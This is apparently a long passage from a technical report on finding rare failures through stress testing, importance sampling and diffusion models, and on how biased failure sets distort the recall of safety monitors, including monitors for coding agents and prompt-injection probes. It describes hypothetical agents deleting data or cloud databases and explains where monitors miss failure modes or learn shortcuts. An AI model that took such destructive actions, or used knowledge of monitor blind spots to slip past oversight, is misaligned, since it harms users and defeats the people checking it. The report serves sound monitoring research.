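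### What the search returns

In its original form, AST returns the single best path it has found, though testers often keep several of the best. Each path comes with its likelihood under the disturbance model, but the search doesn't estimate how often the system fails. If the search finds no failure, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the runs are not independent draws from the natural distribution.

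The failures also have no usable importance weights. In tree search, each choice depends on the results of all earlier runs, so in practice nobody can calculate the proposal probability that a weight requires. A neural network does provide this probability, so a tester could stop the training, draw new runs and weight them. But training has concentrated the network on the failures that earned the highest reward, so the estimate would probably miss other failure modes and still have a small apparent error, like the importance sampling estimates that found only one of two modes.

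The most likely path needn't belong to the most common failure mode. Suppose the first path in the table is the only one in its failure mode, with a probability of 0.001, and another failure mode consists of 5,000 different paths, each with a probability of one in a million. The second mode accounts for five-sixths of all failures, but a perfect search would return the first path.

The most likely failure can also look unlike any real one. The system in the earlier example fails when 100 standard normal disturbances add up to more than 50. In its most likely failure, every disturbance is almost exactly 0.5. In a typical real failure, the disturbances average about 0.52 but vary as much as usual, and about 30% of them are below zero. The nearly constant sequence is the most probable single failure sequence, but random sampling would almost never produce anything so regular. A monitor trained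 on such examples could learn to look for that regularity.

Some of the failures are not very useful because the system did nothing wrong. In two of the three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. They had counted any collision as a failure, and they suggest counting only those the car is responsible for. The same problem arises with a monitor that reads a coding agent's actions. If the search makes the user ask for the wrong database to be deleted, the agent's trajectory may be indistinguishable from a harmless one.

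Another problem is that the search tends to repeat the same kind of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. The likelihood reward doesn't encourage the learner to leave a failure mode once it has found a good path there, so asking for more failures mostly yields variants of that path.

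### Changes that widen the search

Corso, Du and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. To find failures that were the car's fault, they used a published set of driving rules that assigns responsibility for accidents. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run. The penalty for ending a run without such a collision depended on that share instead of on distance. In most of the resulting collisions, the car had behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time.

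The second change rewards variety by giving each new failure a bonus that grows with its average distance from the best failures already found. To measure the distance between two paths, the algorithm cuts each into the same number of segments and compares their average positions segment by segment. With this bonus, the 25 failures included 4 in which the car came too close to a pedestrian and 6 in which one car came too close to the other. The remaining 15 were still caused by pedestrians, since two failures can have paths that are far apart on the road but the same cause. Because of the bonus, the search also no longer aims for the most likely failure. To use this bonus for coding agents, a developer would first have to find a measure of distance between trajectories that reflects how a failure came about.

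Another difficulty arises when the tester cannot measure how close a run came to failing. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that a well-built system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so rewarding likely ones at each step can lead the learner away from failures. They use the algorithm from *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which was designed for video games with rare rewards. It stores the situations it has reached, returns to one without making random moves, and explores only from there. An ordinary learner that makes a random move at 10% of steps has a 0.5% chance of repeating a 50-step sequence exactly, so it rarely explores from the end of one.

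The version of Go-Explore for stress testing identifies a situation by the time step and the approximate disturbance that led to it, and restarts more often from situations that it has rarely visited or that look promising. A second phase then searches for a more likely version of the failure. It trains a neural network from the last step of the failure path for a while, then moves the start back one step and repeats. In the longest scenario, with 100 time steps and no information about distance, Go-Explore found collisions, while tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none. Go-Explore can search longer scenarios, but its reward does not favor finding different kinds of failure.

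Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make one fail but not the other. A developer could use it to look for failures that a new version of an agent introduces, which a monitor built for the old version might miss.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) aims to sample from the whole distribution of failures, with each failure appearing in proportion to its natural likelihood. This distribution is also the ideal proposal in importance sampling. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the algorithm adds noise to examples in small steps until only noise is left, and the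 network learns to reverse the steps. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new examples, which in DiFS are complete sequences of disturbances.

DiFS needs a score for each run that falls as the run gets closer to failure. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the natural distribution, run the simulator and score each run.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate a sequence for any requested score, and set a threshold that the most dangerous 30% or 50% of runs fall below.
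3. Request scores spread evenly between the threshold and the failure level, generate sequences for them and run the simulator to see what scores they really get.
4. Lower the threshold to the same percentile of the new runs, add these runs to the stored data, and retrain the model on stored runs below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent several failure modes without anyone choosing how many beforehand. It also needs no gradients from the simulator, unlike the method in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023).

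Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS trains without importance weights and relies on the requested score to keep failure modes in their natural proportions. Suppose that, among runs with a certain score, one failure mode is naturally 13 times as common as another. If the model reproduces this ratio, the next round of training data will have it too. But if the model drops the rarer mode in one round, later rounds will have few examples to relearn it from, and the algorithm has no step that would detect the loss.

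Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues checked the proportions by comparing the model's output with 1,000 failures from plain Monte Carlo sampling for each test problem. The model's output matched those failures more closely than the output of AST or the cross-entropy method did. For a coding agent that fails once in a million runs, collecting 1,000 failures for the same check would take a billion runs, and a developer who had those failures could validate the monitor on them directly.

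DiFS also assumes that every run starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by giving the model the starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. The model can then generate failures for any chosen start, but the tester still has to decide how many to draw from each. In the paper's simulations, the car crashed in 757 per million runs when the other car came from the north and 1.45 per million when it came from the south. If all four directions were equally common, about 87% of crashes would involve a car from the north and 0.2% a car from the south. In a test set with equal numbers of crashes from each direction, each would make up 25%.

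AST and DiFS both depend on the disturbance model. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. The paper used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measured noise from real sensors. The likelihoods of the failures it found are therefore relative to that specification, and a developer can't use them to estimate how often the truck would fail on the road.

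### Comparison of the methods

In the table, validation means measuring overall recall. Unlike training, this requires the developer to know how common each kind of failure is.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Can its samples be reweighted? | Training or validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | The system or a simulator, and about 1/π runs per failure | Failures in natural proportions and an estimate of prevalence | No need, as all weights are equal | Both, if the developer can afford the runs |
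| Importance sampling with the cross-entropy method | The natural distribution, a score for near misses and a suitable family of proposals | Weighted failures and an estimate of prevalence | Yes, but weights can't restore failure modes that the sample missed | Both, but validation covers only the modes in the sample |
| AST | A simulator with controllable disturbances, their probabilities and preferably a measure of closeness to failure | Likely failure paths, often variants of one mode | Not in practice | Training, and spot checks of a monitor on particular failures, but not overall recall |
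| DiFS | A simulator, a disturbance model and a score for near misses | Varied failures, in natural proportions if training succeeds | Not in its published form, which doesn't calculate the probability of each sample | Training, and validation only after a check against natural failures |

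## Theory: how a biased set of failures changes a monitor's accuracy

The failures a developer gets from search, altered sampling or manufacture can differ from a random sample of natural failures in three ways. First, the data can contain too many failures relative to harmless runs, which a simple formula corrects. Second, the failure modes can appear in the wrong proportions. Weights can correct this, but they make the estimate less certain. Third, some modes can be missing, which no calculation can correct.

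### Too many failures for each harmless run

A developer who trains a monitor on equal numbers of failures and harmless runs is using what epidemiologists call a case-control design. To study a rare disease, epidemiologists often select patients who already have it and compare them with a sample of people who don't. King and Zeng (2001) recommend the design to political scientists in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. In their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly records concern a pair at war. A researcher who keeps all the wars and a small random sample of the other records can save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data.

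The monitor's probabilities will then be far too high, but by a known amount. Let x be what the monitor reads. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a run is a failure are

P(failure | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | failure) / P(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket compares how often x occurs among failures and among harmless runs, which has nothing to do with the prevalence π. If failures make up a share s of the training data, the monitor learns the same first bracket multiplied by s/(1 − s). Taking logarithms and subtracting gives King and Zeng's correction:

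natural log-odds = learned log-odds − ln[((1 − π)/π) × (s/(1 − s))].

Logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the intercept, so correcting for prevalence changes only the intercept. If the training set has equal numbers of failures and non-failures and the true prevalence is one in a million, the correction subtracts ln(999,999), or about 13.8, from the intercept. A run that the monitor gave a 99.9% probability of being a failure then has a corrected probability of about 0.1%.

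Subtracting the same constant from every run's score leaves the runs in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Precision does change, because the odds that a flag is genuine are the recall divided by the false positive rate, times π/(1 − π). The monitor in the earlier example has 99.9% precision on a balanced test set but 0.09% in real use, a difference of the same 13.8 in log-odds.

King and Zeng also describe weighting each failure in the training data by π/s and each harmless run by (1 − π)/(1 − s), instead of correcting the intercept. Weighting can work better when the sample is large and logistic regression has the wrong form for the data, but correcting the intercept is more efficient when the form is right. The two methods may give similar results. In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026), reweighting the classes in a logistic regression mostly shifted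 the intercept and hardly changed the direction in which the model separated them. Class weights therefore probably won't raise the AUROC of a logistic regression monitor by much.

When both kinds of example cost money, King and Zeng see little reason to collect more than about two to five times as many non-events (here, harmless runs) as events (failures). The variance of the estimated difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ is the number of failures and n₀ the number of harmless runs. For a fixed number of failures, five harmless runs per failure bring the variance to within 20% of its minimum. But this advice applies to learning what distinguishes the two groups, and a monitor also needs a threshold. Setting one for a false positive rate of one in a million takes millions of harmless runs, which ordinary traffic supplies cheaply.

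King and Zeng describe a further bias that makes logistic regression underestimate the probability of rare events when it is trained on only a few. In a simple case with one feature, their approximation implies that the fitted intercept is too low by about 0.5 divided by the number of events. With five failures, the estimated probabilities would be about 10% too low, however many harmless runs the developer adds.

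### The wrong mix of failure modes

The correction for the ratio assumes that the failures are a random sample of natural failures. Suppose instead that a developer searched for cases of a coding agent destroying data and found 1,000, which fall into three modes.

| Failure mode | Natural share | Share in the found set | Weight | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup command that follows a misleading folder | 70% | 10% | 7 | 50% |
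| Old copy that overwrites newer files | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 80% |
| Destructive call to a cloud provider | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 95% |

Overall recall is the sum over modes of each mode's share times the monitor's recall on it. On the found set this is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.875. In real use it is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.60, so the monitor misses about 40% of real failures, compared with 12.5% in the test. The 95% confidence interval for the test result, about 85% to 90%, does not account for the difference in shares. Finding more failures in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

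The same distortion affects AUROC, because it is also an average over modes. If the monitor's AUROC were 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 on the three modes, it would be 0.95 on the found set and 0.83 on natural failures.

Dividing each mode's natural share by its share in the found set gives the weights in the table. With these weights, the expected estimate of recall is 0.60, which is correct. But the 100 cleanup failures carry 70% of the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 190 and gives a confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67. Another 10,000 calls to cloud providers would barely change the interval, while 100 more cleanup failures would raise the effective sample size to about 360. A developer who knows the natural shares should therefore focus further effort on the modes with the largest weights.

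Often nobody knows the natural shares. Overall recall on these three modes must then lie between 50% and 95%, and reporting recall for each mode is more honest than reporting one average. Anyone who later learns more about the shares can use the per-mode figures to recalculate overall recall.

Weights for modes also can't correct differences within a mode. The cleanup failures that a search finds may be more blatant than the natural ones, in which case the recall of 50% would also be too high. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that classifiers trained on real trauma images had between 11% and 45% higher recall on generated images than on matched real ones, depending on how the images were generated. The comparison used only about 50 generated images per method, selected by hand, and the selection may have favoured clear examples. People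 who write failures for a monitor's test set are likely to favour clear examples too.

### Missing modes

Let m be the probability that a natural failure belongs to a mode that the test set doesn't contain. Then

true recall = (1 − m) × recall on the modes in the set + m × recall on the missing modes.

The last factor could be anything from 0 to 1. If the three modes in the table cover only 80% of natural failures, m is 20%, and correct weighting can only narrow the true recall to between 48% and 68%. In general, the error from the missing modes is at most m.

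As in importance sampling, weights can't make up for a failure mode that has no examples. Rescaling the other weights to sum to one amounts to assuming that the monitor does as well on the missing modes as on the rest, which is usually optimistic because the monitor had no examples of them to learn from.

A developer can estimate m from independent natural failures with the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of failures. If three modes appear exactly once among 59 natural failures, about 5% of future failures should belong to modes not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on m that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they stop testing. The bound applies to the total probability of all unseen modes, which can be much larger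 than the probability of any single one. If an agent had 1,000 equally common failure modes, each would make up 0.1% of failures, but after 59 failures about 94% of future ones would still belong to unseen modes.

These estimates depend on how finely the developer divides failures into modes and, above all, on independent draws from the natural distribution, which a search doesn't supply. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, study a way of testing software in which a program mutates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The probability of finding a particular error rises as the search learns, which they call adaptive bias, and they propose estimators that allow for it. But even a corrected estimate describes what the search would find next, and users may encounter different modes.

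### Training with weights

A biased set of failures affects training differently, because a monitor can still learn the correct rule from it. In importance-weighted learning, the developer multiplies each example's loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, by its importance weight, so that the average is an unbiased estimate of the loss on natural data. But *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the weights are unnecessary in large samples if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probability for every input. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof. At any input x, the expected log-likelihood of the true parameters minus that of any other parameters is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters are therefore best at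 every x, however often x occurs.

Weights matter when a monitor can't do well on all three modes at once. Suppose the developer has to choose between two versions of a simple monitor with equal false positive rates. Version A has the recalls in the table (50%, 80% and 95%), and version B has recalls of 80%, 75% and 40%. On the found set, A catches 87.5% of failures and B catches 51%, so unweighted training would favour A. Among natural failures, A catches 60% and B catches 77%, so weighted training would favour B if the sample were large enough.

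How large it has to be is the subject of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. For a choice among H candidate monitors on the basis of n weighted failures, their result implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

true miss rate ≤ weighted miss rate + 2ML/(3n) + √(2d₂L/n), where L = ln(H/δ).

M is the largest possible weight, and d₂ is the average squared weight over the distribution of found failures. In the example, M is 7 and d₂ is about 5.2. The effective sample size, n/d₂, is about 190. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 prompts by testing them on 1,000 natural failures can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 15 percentage points above the measured one. With the 1,000 weighted failures, the margin grows to 37 points. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is smaller. But a lower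 bound in the same paper also depends on d₂, so a tighter analysis wouldn't remove the problem.

The formula requires a largest weight, and often there isn't one. Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) shows that weights are unbounded even for two normal distributions with the same spread and means of 0 and 0.05. Cortes and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that needs only a finite d₂, with an error that shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). In their test on artificial two-dimensional data, learning went well when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters. At 0.3 times the width, where d₂ is infinite, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points dominated the rest. Capping the largest weights, a common remedy, made no difference until the cap affected the top 1% of weights, and then performance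 got worse. Grouping examples with similar weights and giving each example its group's average weight worked better.

### Why deep networks can ignore the weights

A large neural network can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of weighting also faded when they trained the language model BERT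 to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this by how gradient descent behaves once a network separates the training data. For a linear classifier, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and repeating an example doesn't move that boundary.

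Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the loss function. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a correctly classified example with margin z has a loss of about e^(−z). Multiplying this by a weight w gives e^(−(z − ln w)), so a weight of 256 shifts the margin by only 5.5, which becomes negligible as training pushes all margins higher. With a loss of 1/z, the same weight gives 1/(z/w), which rescales the margin, so the weight keeps its influence as margins grow. They prove that with such losses, weights still affect the classifier even when the model fits all its training data. In their image experiments, these losses gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. The best weights differed from the ordinary importance weights. In their theoretical analysis, where one class is τ times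 as common as the other, the guarantee holds for a weight near τ³.

Stopping training early is simpler. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without re-weighting, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions at similar speeds, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without re-weighting, so re-weighting helps only while training is incomplete.

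An activation probe is much smaller than a deep network, and weights can still work there. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse retraining only the last layer of a network, which is mathematically close to training a probe. They look for the weight that makes the error rates on both classes equal. If d is the number of activation values that the layer reads, n the number of examples and s the share of the rarer class, this weight is

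(1 − s)/s + [(1 − s)/s − 1] × δ/(2s − δ), with δ = d/n.

With s and δ both at 20%, the right weight is 7, although the common class is only 4 times as large. The formula works only if δ is below 2s, so the number of failures must be more than half the number of activation values. A probe that reads 4,000 values would need over 2,000 failures. The formula assumes normally distributed activations, squared loss and no regularisation, so a regularised probe may need fewer. Equal error rates are also a strange goal for a monitor of rare failures, because its false positive rate has to be far below its miss rate.

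This is not a serious obstacle for class weights, because a developer can correct the ratio after training by moving the threshold. But moving the threshold can't correct the balance between failure modes, so if a large network ignores the weights on cleanup failures, the developer has to change the data by obtaining more cleanup failures or dropping some of the other failures. Repeating the existing cleanup failures won't help, because that is equivalent to weighting them. Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting works better than dropping examples when data are limited, but their comparison concerns models too small to fit all their training data.

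### When the monitor learns the source

Developers often take failures from a simulator or a language model and harmless runs from real traffic. King and Zeng warn against the equivalent mistake in medicine of comparing liver cancer patients from the local hospital with a random sample of the population. Besides having the disease, the patients differ from the sample in having sought care and found the right specialist. One remedy they suggest is to draw the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy.

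The log-odds formula makes the error explicit. Write p(x | failure) for the natural distribution of failures and q(x | failure) for the found ones. If the harmless runs are natural, the monitor learns

log-odds for natural failures + ln[q(x | failure) / p(x | failure)],

apart from the constant for the ratio. The added term measures how typical x is of the source. Suppose half of the generated failures involve a folder called "backup_final", compared with 0.5% of real ones. Any run with that folder gains 4.6 in log-odds, so harmless runs that contain it set off false alarms. A real failure without it loses 0.7 and is a little easier to miss. A test set from the same source would reward the monitor for both errors.

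Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images know this problem well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that common datasets store real images as JPEGs and generated ones as PNGs, so a detector partly learns to recognise the file format. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a remedy, making each fake by reconstructing a real image so that the two have the same content and size.

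Text has less obvious signatures. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones from other datasets. Accuracy was over 98% on prompts from the same datasets. They then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites. Paraphrasing the rewrites brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had largely learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

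Shortcuts can arise even when all the examples come from the same runs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails or files an agent reads. In the standard test, the harmless examples are other moments in the attacked conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers about the position in the conversation and the length of the text reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test. When Kale and Vishwanath instead compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the hidden instruction, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 in applications that were part of the training data.

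They then added clean twins and "look-alikes" to the training data. Look-alikes are harmless notices with the same formatting as the attacks. The table shows the share of harmless cases that the probes flagged, as a median across six models, again in applications from the training data. The last column is for harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

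| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins mostly remove the shortcut based on position, and look-alikes mostly remove the one based on formatting, so a developer has to anticipate each shortcut to remove it. Kale and Vishwanath mention that another shortcut may remain in applications the probe has seen, because their benchmark reuses a single attacker account in each application. Their full method also adds unformatted attacks and ordinary moments from clean runs. With a threshold set on normal traffic, it still flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, it flagged only 58% of unformatted attacks at the default threshold, compared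 with 95% for the standard probe, but it ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also uses harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, and draws its validation and test data from different distributions.

Models don't always use a difference between sources as a shortcut. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found that a classifier could detect a signature in synthetic training questions, but language models trained on those questions showed no measurable tendency to rely on it. Running the monitor itself on harmless trajectories from the source that produced the failures is therefore a useful test. If it flags a much larger share of these than of ordinary runs, it has probably learned to recognize the source.

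Stress testing and importance sampling already produce such harmless trajectories, since many of their runs come close to failure without failing. These runs make good training data because they share the failures' simulator and unusual disturbances. If all the failures are artificial, adding real traffic to the training set is risky, because every training example that looks real is then harmless and the monitor can learn to rely on that. A developer can avoid this by using real traffic only to set the threshold and measure false alarms.

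### When to oversample on purpose

To minimise expected damage instead of the number of missed failures, a developer should weight each failure mode in the training set by its natural share times the damage one such failure does. A cleanup command may destroy a folder that the user can restore, while a call to a cloud provider can delete a company's database along with its backups. If a cloud failure does 20 times as much damage as either of the others, cloud failures should make up about half of the weighted training set, ten times their natural share. The search that returned 70% cloud failures came closer to that share than a random sample would have.

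The amount of damage each failure does can also change which version of the monitor is better. Version B catches 77% of natural failures, and version A catches 60%. But if a cloud failure does 20 times as much damage as any other failure, A prevents 77% of the damage and B only 59%, assuming that a flag comes in time to stop the failure. The two versions prevent equal damage when a cloud failure does about seven times as much damage as the others. A developer who doesn't know whether the true ratio is above or below seven can't yet tell which version is better, and more test data won't settle it.

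Oversampling a severe mode is reasonable in a test set too. A random sample of 59 natural failures would contain about three cloud failures, too few to measure recall on them. The developer can include 59 or more cloud failures, as long as they report recall on that mode separately and weight it at its natural 5% when calculating overall recall. Without that weighting, version A would again appear to catch 87.5% of failures.

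## Simulation experiments on vehicles, aircraft and trained agents

Engineers who test cars and aircraft usually have a simulator and a model of how likely each disturbance is, so most experiments with reweighted sampling and directed search come from their field. Their papers typically report a speed-up over plain Monte Carlo sampling, but they variously measure it in miles, simulated runs or hours.

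### Lane changes and highway traffic

Zhao and colleagues tested how a simulated automated car responded to another car moving into its lane. The automated car had cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo. Instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded 403,581 lane changes. The gap between the cars was closing in roughly 174,000 of these, and the team used those to fit distributions for the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. They then used the cross-entropy method to find altered distributions of the gap and the time to collision that made dangerous events more common.

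The table shows how far the car had to drive before the 80% confidence interval came within 20% of the estimate. A conflict means the car came within about 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper.

| Event | Miles with plain sampling | Miles with importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

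Much of this speed-up comes from skipping ordinary driving, which is legitimate because the study concerns only crashes during lane changes. In the recordings, a lane change with a closing gap happened once every 7.64 miles. The figures for plain sampling include all of those miles, while the accelerated tests cover only the lane change itself. Estimating the conflict rate took 364 simulated lane changes instead of 5,900, a factor of 16. For crashes, the factor would be about 70 if each test covered the same distance. Importance sampling helps more with crashes because they are rarer. The paper's sample-size formula implies that about one lane change in 140 led to a conflict and one in 150,000 to a crash.

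O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including the neural network that turns camera images into steering. Their simulator reproduces about 2 km of a Californian highway with five other cars controlled by networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The random disturbances include each car's starting position, angle and speed, and 404 weights of the network that drives the other cars. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

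Most of the measurements were on a simpler system that uses laser range-finding instead of a camera. The cross-entropy method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, and estimates with 2 to 16 times lower variance, depending on the threshold. The rarest events had a probability of around one in 100,000. With the camera system, the method produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs.

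These factors don't count the runs needed to find the proposal. For the laser system, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times the 100,000 used for the final estimate. For a single estimate, the method therefore saves runs only if it lowers the variance more than sixfold, although a developer can reuse a proposal for several thresholds. At the strictest threshold in the paper, the 100,000 weighted runs gave a rate of 20 per million with a standard error of 9. Plain sampling would have needed only about 160,000 runs for the same error.

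Importance sampling may also have missed some failures. Its estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at three of the four thresholds for the laser system and at all four for the camera system. In one case, importance sampling gave 108 dangerous runs per 100,000, with a standard error of 9.5, while 1.3 million plain runs gave 133, with a standard error of 3.2. That gap of 2.5 standard errors could be due to chance, and the results at different thresholds aren't independent because they come from the same runs. But missed failure modes would also produce this pattern.

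The measure of danger also affected the mix of failures. It was based on time to collision, calculated from the centre of the car, which makes a sideswipe look more dangerous than a head-on or rear-end crash. Sideswipes were therefore frequent among the runs rated most dangerous, and training data for a monitor drawn from those runs would contain too many of them.

Most moments of a drive have nothing to do with a crash, so Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), remove those moments from the data before training the network that controls the surrounding cars. Michigan Engineering (2023) explains that test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time. Feng and colleagues report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural driving. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks, using augmented reality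 to add simulated traffic. The method relies on prior knowledge of the vehicle, and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that it becomes less efficient when the tested vehicle doesn't match that knowledge.

### A flight management system

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictors in Flight Management Systems*, compared AST with plain Monte Carlo sampling and the cross-entropy method. They tested a trajectory predictor from a commercial system still in development. The predictor turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path, including a length for every turn. Each run was a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints, and it failed if any of these lengths differed by more than 10 feet from the one implied by the turn's angle and radius.

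An expert set the distributions for the direction and distance between consecutive waypoints, with an average distance of 50 nautical miles. The wind distribution came from weather data. AST used tree search, with a reward for likely routes and large discrepancies. The team also drew real routes from a navigation database, which is how the developers normally look for failures. Each method had 5,000 runs.

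| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | – |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 |

AST behaved much like plain sampling for about the first 500 runs, then concentrated on variants of the failures it had found. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly. The count of 4,394 is therefore a poor measure of how many separate faults the software had. But AST also found failures that the other methods missed. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the software extended a turn about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

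The cross-entropy method might have done better with a different proposal. The team set the starting proposal by hand, cutting the average distance between waypoints from 50 nautical miles to 1. A route of such short legs is so improbable under the original distribution that the weights are practically zero, so the 24 failures are almost useless for estimating a failure rate. A proposal that shortened only one leg would have kept the weights much larger.

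Moss and colleagues conclude that AST's failures were about ten times as likely as those from plain sampling. However, they define relative likelihood as a ratio of log-likelihoods. The logarithms of such small probabilities are negative, so by that definition their value of 13.1 would mean that AST's failures were less likely. It is therefore unclear which method's failures were more likely.

The navigation database result matters most for building monitors. None of the 5,000 real routes failed, and the largest discrepancy was about a sixtieth of the threshold. The failures that AST found were likely only under the expert's distribution, and they may almost never happen on routes that aircraft fly.

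### A commercial self-driving truck

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues used AST and DiFS to test a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In plain Monte Carlo runs, a simple driver model common in academic work crashed 40.1% of the time, while the commercial software had no crashes in 2,000 runs.

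AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 runs and then produced 300 more. With AST, 94.6% of these ended in a collision, at a computing cost of about 2 cents per collision. With DiFS, only nine did, at about 52 cents each. The DiFS collisions were more varied than AST's, which all followed a similar pattern. The DiFS collisions were also more probable under the noise model, even though AST is supposed to look for the most likely failure.

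Of the nine DiFS collisions, the team blames five on the truck's software. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. DiFS also produced ten near misses, which could serve as harmless examples in a monitor's training data.

The team applied principal component analysis to 300 AST failures, which describes each noise sequence as a combination of a few basic patterns that account for as much of the variation as possible. The failures fell into three clusters, and the team converted each cluster back into a typical noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. A developer could use such clusters to measure a monitor's recall on each failure mode separately. But the first three components explained only about 40% of the variance, so the clusters leave out a lot of detail.

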